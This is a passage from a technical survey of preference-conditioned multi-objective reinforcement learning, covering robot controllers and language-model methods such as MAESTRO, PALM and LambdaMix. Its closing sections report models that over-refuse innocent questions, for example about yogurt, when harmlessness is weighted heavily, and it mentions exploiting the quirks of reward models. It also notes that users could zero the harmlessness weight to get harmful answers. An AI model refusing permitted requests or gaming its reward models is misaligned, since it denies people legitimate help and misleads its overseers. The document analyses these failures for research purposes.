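At equal weights, the conditioned policy beats the fixed baseline on all four measures. Its results were similar to those of policies trained with the same method for one fixed weighting each, which is a fairer comparison. Replacing the Beta formula with a learned blending network reduced hypervolume from 0.20 to 0.14 on walking but only from 314 to 306 on getting up.

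The policies also ran on a real G1 without further training. As expected, the robot used little effort to rise at one extreme weighting, but a push could disrupt the movement. At the other extreme, it rose more forcefully and withstood the push. The paper reports no measurements from these trials, so they show that the effect had the same direction as in simulation, but not how large it was. The method is designed mainly for two objectives, and the robot had no cameras or other external sensors.

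*PROMO* reports measured results from a four-legged robot whose controller has three adjustable objectives: following commands, keeping the body stable and saving energy. Rewards that shape the gait, such as the timing of foot contacts, have fixed weights. This separation improved reliability. With the chosen design, falls occurred in 6% of difficult tests, compared with up to 21.8% for the alternatives, which also followed the weighting less well. The actor's loss also includes a small term with the same purpose as D3PO's diversity term.

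The average rank correlation was 0.84 over 100 simulated weightings. It was 0.66 in a comparison with only four weightings, where MOPPO scored 0.49. Scores from tests with different sets of weightings therefore aren't comparable.

The same policy then controlled a Unitree Go2 through three kinds of commanded movement, with five trials per condition. Each figure below is the change from equal weights when one objective is weighted 0.8 and the others 0.1 each.

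| Favoured objective | Measure | Recorded route | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving energy | Energy per metre | −18% | −30% | −11% |
| Following commands | Position error | −24% | −26% | −39% |
| Stability | Peak tilt | −19% | −59% | −9% |

All nine changes are in the right direction, but a user who asks for "stability" may not get everything the word suggests. During slow movement, that setting kept the body level while the error in the robot's velocity reached 2.2 metres per second.

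*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) trains a single humanoid policy whose behaviour ranges from strictly following velocity commands to yielding when someone pushes the robot. The paper demonstrates the policy on a Booster T1 robot without force sensors.

Yang, Wu and Jing (2026), in *MO-VLA*, let the user state the weighting in words. A language model splits "open the drawer carefully" into the task and a weighting, such as 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for safety. On a simulated drawer task, five instructions from "rapidly" to "precisely" moved a robot arm steadily from efficient to safe behaviour, and its behaviour at the two extremes came close to that of specialist policies. The specialists and the original imitation policy barely changed across the instructions, but they had no weighting input, so this comparison is weak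 evidence of how well MO-VLA responds to the weighting. All tests of these trade-offs were in simulation.

### Seven weights for a moving character

AMOR, which Alegre and colleagues developed at Disney Research, makes animated characters and robots copy recorded human movements. Its seven objectives cover upper-body joints, lower-body joints, foot joints, hand and foot positions, body orientation, velocity, and smoothness. These objectives conflict because human recordings include movements that the character can't physically reproduce. Following a fast dance closely, for example, makes the joints jitter.

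Training used MOPPO and took about five days per character on one graphics card. The characters were a simulated humanoid with 36 joint movements and a two-legged robot with 20.

For each of three movements, Alegre and colleagues ran the humanoid at 8,192 random weightings and found that none of the resulting return vectors dominated another. This shows a wide range of trade-offs, but not that each trade-off matches the weighting the agent was given. In a more direct test, they set the smoothness weight to three values and ran 32,768 episodes at each. The distribution of smoothness scores shifted as intended. They don't report the same test for the other six weights, or a rank correlation for any of them.

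Although the conditioned policy gave more control, ordinary PPO with equal weights learned faster and earned a higher total reward than the conditioned policy did at those weights. Alegre and colleagues expect longer training to narrow the gap.

Adjustable weights were most useful for transfer to the real robot. During a dance, the physical robot jittered much more than the simulated one. Raising the smoothness weight reduced the jitter and made the two robots' motion more similar. With a fixed-weight policy, an engineer would have had to guess a higher weight and train for another five days.

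### Changing the weighting during an episode

A user can change the weighting partway through a task, but agents usually train with one weighting per episode, so a sudden change can put them in unfamiliar situations. A delivery robot that has been driving like Fast may be going at full speed when w drops to 0.2, but Frugal's training episodes rarely included such speeds. The policy also can't prepare for an unannounced change, because its critic predicts future returns as if the current weighting will last.

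De las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights during a single *Tetris* game of 1,000 steps. For the first half, the agent had weights of 0.5 each on clearing several lines and dropping pieces quickly, and none on rotation. At step 500, all the weight moved to rotation. The agent began rotating pieces much more often after a short delay, which they attribute to the network's memory of earlier steps. In simulation, *PCHC* switched a humanoid from one extreme weighting to the other in the middle of a task, and the humanoid adjusted without falling. Both results are demonstrations, and neither includes a failure rate. *PROMO* kept every weighting fixed throughout its trials.

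AMOR's hardest movement, a double pirouette on the physical robot, needed weights that changed during the movement. A high velocity weight at the start let the robot build up enough spin, and a higher smoothness weight near the end helped it come out of the turn. Alegre and colleagues found this schedule by adjusting the weights on the robot itself, which took about a day, and the result went beyond what an earlier fixed-weight controller could do. They had to choose the early weights with the later part of the movement in mind because the policy couldn't plan ahead in this way.

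The researchers also trained a second policy to choose the weights, up to 50 times a second, while the first stayed frozen. The second policy's reward came from a network trained to distinguish the character's movements from the recordings. On the simulated humanoid, this reduced the average joint error to 9.55 degrees, from 10.02 with equal weights. The chosen weights also give some insight into what the network responds to. For instance, velocity weights rose at the start of a spin, and tracking weights rose during two high punches. The pattern changed when the network received 2 frames at a time instead of 30, so the weights partly reflect how the researchers set up the network.

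## Reward models learned from people, and language models

An engineer can measure a walking robot's energy use in joules, but there is no formula for how helpful or harmless a written answer is. For qualities that have no formula, developers ask people to compare pairs of examples. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts which example a person would prefer. The model's output serves as the reward.

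### From comparisons to a reward

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If the model gives two answers scores of r₁ and r₀, it predicts that a person prefers the first with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₀))

The predicted probability that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores. An option that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

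Developers usually train a separate reward model for each quality, so their scores are in unrelated units. A model's scale depends on how consistently people choose, not on how much the difference matters to them. Suppose people pick the less harmful of two typical answers 95% of the time, but the more helpful one only 70% of the time. The score gap is then 2.94 points for harmlessness and 0.85 for helpfulness, so with equal weights harmlessness has about three and a half times the influence.

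Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn all the objectives together. Each question shows a teacher two short stretches of behaviour and a weighting w, and asks which stretch is better for a user with those weights. The model predicts that the teacher prefers the first with probability

exp(w · R₁) / (exp(w · R₁) + exp(w · R₀))

where R₁ and R₀ are the discounted totals of the learned reward vector over the two stretches.

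Comparing runs under mixed weightings lets the learner put the objectives on a common scale. A teacher who compares the delivery robot's Fast and Balanced runs will choose Balanced when the weight on speed is below 2/3 and Fast when it is above. The learner can infer from this switching point that Fast's lead on speed is half its deficit on energy saving. If the teacher made no mistakes and judged one objective at a time, the answers would show only which run was faster and which saved more energy.

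### The consistent teacher

Mu and colleagues prove that comparisons under all weightings are enough to recover a convex Pareto front, and that comparisons on each objective separately are enough for a front of any shape. For each weighting, the first proof keeps every policy that the teacher ranks below no other. This would require comparing every possible policy, so the proof shows that the comparisons contain enough information, but not how to train an agent from them. The proof also doesn't account for ties. With all the weight on speed, the procedure would keep every policy that ties for fastest, including any that waste energy.

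The assumptions about the teacher matter more. The teacher must be able to judge any two stretches under any weighting, give answers that don't change over time, and never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such answers don't guarantee that a true reward vector lies behind them, though Mu and colleagues consider that a reasonable conclusion. Suppose the teacher judges runs by their largest weighted gap to the ideal point (10, 10), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. This teacher consistently prefers a delivery driven half like Fast and half like Balanced, with returns of (8.5, 4), to a delivery driven entirely in either style. But if the two halves of the route are alike, any reward that adds up step by step (ignoring discounting) puts the mixed delivery exactly halfway between the other two, so no reward vector can reproduce this teacher's choices.

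The experiments didn't test these assumptions, because a script acted as the teacher. It computed the true weighted return of each stretch and always chose the stretch with the higher return. Each round of feedback covered 300 pairs under 10 weightings each, or 3,000 answers, which would be a lot to ask of a person. The agent learned with the envelope backup, and the baseline was the same algorithm trained on the true rewards.

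Learned rewards matched the baseline's expected utility on *Deep Sea Treasure* and *Fruit Tree*. On a task with rare rewards, expected utility was close to optimal but hypervolume was lower. The learned rewards gave higher expected utility on a simulated energy store and did better on both measures on a simulated highway. The script's answers contain no information beyond the true rewards, so these gains must come from the learned rewards being easier to optimise. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that real teachers may break their assumptions, and suggest ranking methods that tolerate circular preferences.

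### Language models as actors

PPO can train a language model as an actor-critic agent. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the rewards arrive when the answer is complete. For a prompt x and an answer y, the usual quantity to maximise is the average of

w · r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x, w) / π₀(y | x, w) )

where r lists the scores from the reward models and π₀ is the model before this training. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, which also limits how far it can exploit flaws in the reward models.

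The critic predicts the final scores from an unfinished answer. If the answer to a dangerous question begins with an apology, the predicted harmlessness rises and the predicted helpfulness falls. The opening words therefore have a positive advantage for harmlessness and a negative one for helpfulness, and the weights on the two objectives determine whether training makes those words more likely.

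#### Separate runs, merged models and conditioned models

The most direct method is a separate PPO run for each weighting. Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces this to one run per objective. All the runs start from the same model, and the user's weights then average the finished models' parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

Averaging can produce a model for any weighting without more training, but the averaged models are not trained further. A network's behaviour isn't linear in its parameters, so the average of two good models isn't necessarily a good compromise between them. Bone soups, a later variant, trains the models on mixtures of the rewards before merging them.

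Other methods train one model for all weightings and differ in how they supply the weighting to it. Conditional Language Policy, from 2024, trains several sets of parameters together, combining them according to the weighting. Another version puts the weighting in the prompt. Panacea, also from 2024, uses low-rank adapters, which leave a large weight matrix frozen and add the product of two much thinner matrices to it. The weighting sets the strength of some of each adapter's directions.

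MOC, the two-gradient method of He and colleagues, puts the weights before the prompt as numbers, each after a special marker. On prompts from a standard assistant dataset, MOC reached a hypervolume of 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, compared with 6.8 for separate runs and 6.1 for rewarded soups. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC reached 10.2, compared with 9.0 for separate runs and 8.9 for rewarded soups. The separate runs covered only five weightings, while MOC covered eleven, but that alone is unlikely to explain a twofold gap. A model trained well for one weighting should be hard to beat at that weighting, so the separate runs probably needed more training or better tuning. The separate runs matched MOC's perfect score for putting the results in the order of the weights.

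Some models follow stated preferences without such training. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) put four preferences in the prompt and had a language model grade the answers from 1 to 5. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored at least 3 on all four preferences 70% of the time, up from 43% without the preferences in the prompt. A 0.6-billion-parameter model improved only from 14% to 19%. The preferences had equal weights, so this test doesn't show whether the models can follow unequal ones.

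### MAESTRO

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) introduces MAESTRO, which states the weighting in plain English. A prompt might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective and an instruction to favour those with higher weights.

MAESTRO also learns which weightings to practise on. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution with one parameter αₖ per objective, and an adversary adjusts these parameters to make the policy's average weighted return as low as possible:

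maximise over policies: min over α: average of w · J(w), with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

Here J(w) is the return vector when the policy is given the weighting w. Training starts with uniform draws (every αₖ = 1) and repeats three steps.

1. Test the policy. Draw eight weightings, generate an answer for each and score it on every objective. Replace each score with a smoothed version of its rank in the batch, between 0 and 1, and take the weighted sum.
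2. Update the adversary. Multiply each αₖ by exp(−ηgₖ), where gₖ estimates how fast the average score from the first step rises with αₖ, and η is 0.1 for two objectives.
3. Update the policy. Draw 64 new weightings from the updated distribution, generate answers and run PPO with a vector critic, combining the advantages before clipping.

The ranks keep an objective with numerically large rewards from dominating the adversary. PPO still uses the original rewards.

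Suppose a batch has only three weightings, (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9), with scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7. The balanced weighting has the lowest score, so both parameters rise by about 0.3%, which makes balanced weightings slightly more common. If every update were like this one, the roughly 470 updates in one of the paper's main runs would raise both parameters from 1 to about 5.

#### Front quality and cost

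Lee and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on two assistant datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and on summaries of Reddit posts. They tested 11 weightings for each pair of objectives. The table gives the BeaverTails results, averaged over five seeds. The GPU hours are for the harmless–helpful pair. Rewards-in-Context is a supervised method that puts target scores in the prompt.

| Method | GPU hours | Harmless–helpful: hypervolume | Lowest weighted return | Humour–helpful: hypervolume | Lowest weighted return |
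|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 |
| Bone soups | 18.78 or more | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 |
| One run per weighting | 101.94 | – | – | – | – |

MAESTRO led clearly on both pairs. On summaries, its hypervolume was about the same as that of bone soups (1.478 against 1.470), and its average weighted return ranked third. The two reward models for that task hardly conflict, so there was little trade-off to learn.

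Training eleven specialists in separate runs took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 hours each. MAESTRO's single run therefore took about as much GPU time as one specialist, so the saving depends on how many specialists the operator would otherwise train. Lee and colleagues write that MAESTRO matches or exceeds the separate runs. Their evidence is in the plots of the fronts, since the hypervolume results don't include the separate runs.

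The trained model also responded to objectives it hadn't been trained on together. After training on one pair, its range on the other pair was four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prompts. Removing the descriptions of the objectives narrowed the range at the extremes.

### Low return or poor training?

The adversary moves training towards weightings with low returns, but a low return doesn't always mean the policy needs more practice. A perfect delivery robot earns 10 at either end of the weight range and only 7 in the middle third, where no policy does better. The best weighted return is convex in the weights, so it can't be higher in the middle than at both ends.

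Suppose the robot acts optimally except at w = 0.9, where it acts like Brisk, with returns of (8, 4), instead of Fast. It earns 7.6 there, 1.5 less than it could. At w = 0.5 it earns 7, the best possible return. The adversary would increase practice at 0.5 because the return is lower there, even though the robot has nothing left to learn at that weight.

Using ranks doesn't remove this effect. A perfect robot given uniformly drawn weightings has a rank-based score of about 0.77 at w = 0.9 and 0.5 throughout the middle third.

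Lee and colleagues found that MAESTRO's weighted return was much lower near the centre than at the corners. They take this as a sign that the adversary focuses on real conflicts between objectives, but a fully trained model would show the same pattern. They also describe the rank-based update as a heuristic except in the ideal case where one policy is optimal at every weighting.

The ablation suggests that the adversary does more than favour balanced weightings. Of three fixed distributions, the one that drew mostly balanced weightings (both parameters at 5) worked best on HH-RLHF's harmless–helpful pair and worst on its humour–helpful pair. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. The gain could still come from changing the distribution gradually during training, rather than from adapting it to the policy's results. Training with a schedule fixed in advance would separate the two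 explanations.

A better target would be the shortfall, the difference between the best attainable return and the return the policy earns. Measuring it directly requires training a specialist for every weighting, which MAESTRO avoids. But the best attainable return is convex in the weights, so a few specialists are enough to compute an upper limit on it.

### How few models are enough

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to build a small collection of policies that includes a near-optimal one for every weighting. Its algorithm, PALM, starts with a grid of weightings that is finer for small weights. It trains a new policy only where it can't show that an existing one is good enough, then removes policies that the others make redundant.

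Suppose PALM has trained the robot at w = 0 and w = 1, where the best returns are both 10. At w = 0.5, the best return is at most 10 by convexity, but the stored policies earn only 5.5, so PALM trains there and finds Balanced, which earns 7. The upper limit then rises in a straight line from 7 at w = 0.5 to 10 at w = 1. The largest relative gap in this range is 12.5%, at w = 2/3, where the limit is 8 and the stored policies earn 7. By symmetry, the same holds below 0.5. With a tolerance of 15%, PALM stops with three policies.

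For d objectives, Kim and colleagues prove that the collection needs at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))^(d−1)

policies. Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, some policy then earns at least 1 − 2μ of the best weighted return, minus at most 3dα times the largest total of absolute rewards that any policy can achieve. With μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the formula allows 1,109 policies for two objectives and more than 900,000 for three.

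In experiments, far fewer were enough. The table shows the largest collection for each task.

| Task | Objectives | Weightings in grid | Policies computed | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

Kim and colleagues judged each collection of policies by its worst shortfall on separate test weightings. PALM generally did better than the same number of policies at evenly spaced or random weightings. However, those baselines computed only the policies they kept, while PALM computed at least about twice as many and chose among them. In a fairer comparison, an evenly spaced grid that used PALM's search and computed a similar number of policies also generally did worse than PALM. The "best" return in these tests is what the same training or decoding method achieves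 at that weighting, not a true optimum.

Spacing the preference weights evenly can produce a redundant model. On a question about killing rabbits for fun, the model with evenly spaced weights of (0.5, 0.5) gave nearly the same answer as the one at (0, 1). PALM instead used weights of about (0.70, 0.30), and the resulting answer differed from those at both (0, 1) and (1, 0).

These results weaken the argument that conditioning saves resources. If four models are enough, an operator doesn't need eleven specialists, although finding the right four still takes extra runs. A small collection also gives coarse control, because users with different weightings often get the same model. They lose little weighted return, but they can't make the small adjustments that a well-trained conditioned model allows.

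### Training without a critic

Many developers now train language models with critic-free methods such as GRPO. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, apply GRPO to conditioned models. Their method, LambdaMix, has one low-rank adapter per objective, and each affected weight matrix becomes

W(w) = W₀ + c · (w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ + …)

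where W₀ is the frozen original, BₖAₖ is the adapter for objective k and c is a constant. At use time this resembles rewarded soups, but LambdaMix trains the mixtures themselves. The same weights mix the adapters that generate the answers and combine the rewards, after separate normalisation, in the update. Each adapter therefore learns from all the objectives. Training starts at equal weights and gradually includes more extreme ones.

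The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each range is the highest average score minus the lowest across 11 weightings.

| Version | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Adapter mixture varies, reward weights fixed | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights vary, adapter mixture fixed | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
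| Both fixed | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Weighting in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Almost all of the control comes from varying the reward weights and the adapter mixture together. If the reward weights are fixed, every mixture learns the same compromise, and if the mixture is fixed, training never links a change in the adapters to a change in the goal.

On maths problems with formatting instructions, raising the weight on accuracy from 0 to 1 raised a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 47% to 95% and lowered its compliance with the instructions from 98% to 75%, with no reversals in either. LambdaMix had the highest hypervolume on both tasks for all three Qwen models, but a method that routes between separately trained adapters beat it on Olmo 3 7B. Separate normalisation helped all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, and two of the four on maths. It helped neither of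 the two models tested on a third task, rewriting comments.

One run used 32,000 generated answers, the same as prompt conditioning, while five specialists used 160,000 in total. All the conditioned baselines were also critic-free, so the study doesn't show what a critic would have added. It also doesn't settle whether weights work better in adapters than in prompts. Its prompt-conditioned model responded weakly to the weights, but the comparison didn't include MAESTRO, which covers a wide range using the prompt alone.

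In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) avoid weighting the rewards, arguing that differences in scale and calibration make reward weights an unreliable control. Their critic-free method, PRISM, gives one shared model a learned prefix for each reward and another for bad answers. For each token, it weights the model's outputs under the reward prefixes by the user's coefficients, adds them up, and subtracts a multiple of the output under the bad-answer prefix. This takes more computation because the model must process the text under every prefix. In Karouzos and Aletras's tests, PRISM's scores varied less than LambdaMix's when the weighting changed.

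### Errors in the reward models

A reward model's errors matter more as its weight rises, because the other objectives do less to counteract them. Suppose a harmlessness model wrongly gives 2 extra points for refusing an innocent question, and refusing lowers the helpfulness score by 3 points. At equal weights, refusing changes the weighted reward by 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the language model learns to answer. With weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, the change is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = +1.0, so the model learns to refuse. The error affects behaviour only when the harmlessness weight is above 0.6, so an operator who tests the model only at equal weights will miss it.

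Lee and colleagues found a real case of this on HH-RLHF. When harmlessness had a high weight, models refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a second one, which no method had trained on, penalised them. Under the second set of reward models, every method's scores for both harmlessness and helpfulness fell as the weight on harmlessness became large. BeaverTails didn't have this problem because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is usually right.

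A front measured with the training reward models can't reveal such errors. When Lee and colleagues scored the same answers with the second set of reward models, MAESTRO stayed ahead on both datasets, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind, which suggests that it had learned the quirks of the training reward models.

An objective's name can also mislead users about what its weight does. The "humour" score in these tests comes from a classifier that, according to Lee and colleagues, scores brief, casual replies higher than long explanations. Raising the weight on this score may therefore make answers shorter without making them funnier.

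Even an accurate harmlessness model offers no protection when its weight is zero. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users could lower this weight to get harmful answers, and recommend that developers test the available settings before release and restrict them where necessary.
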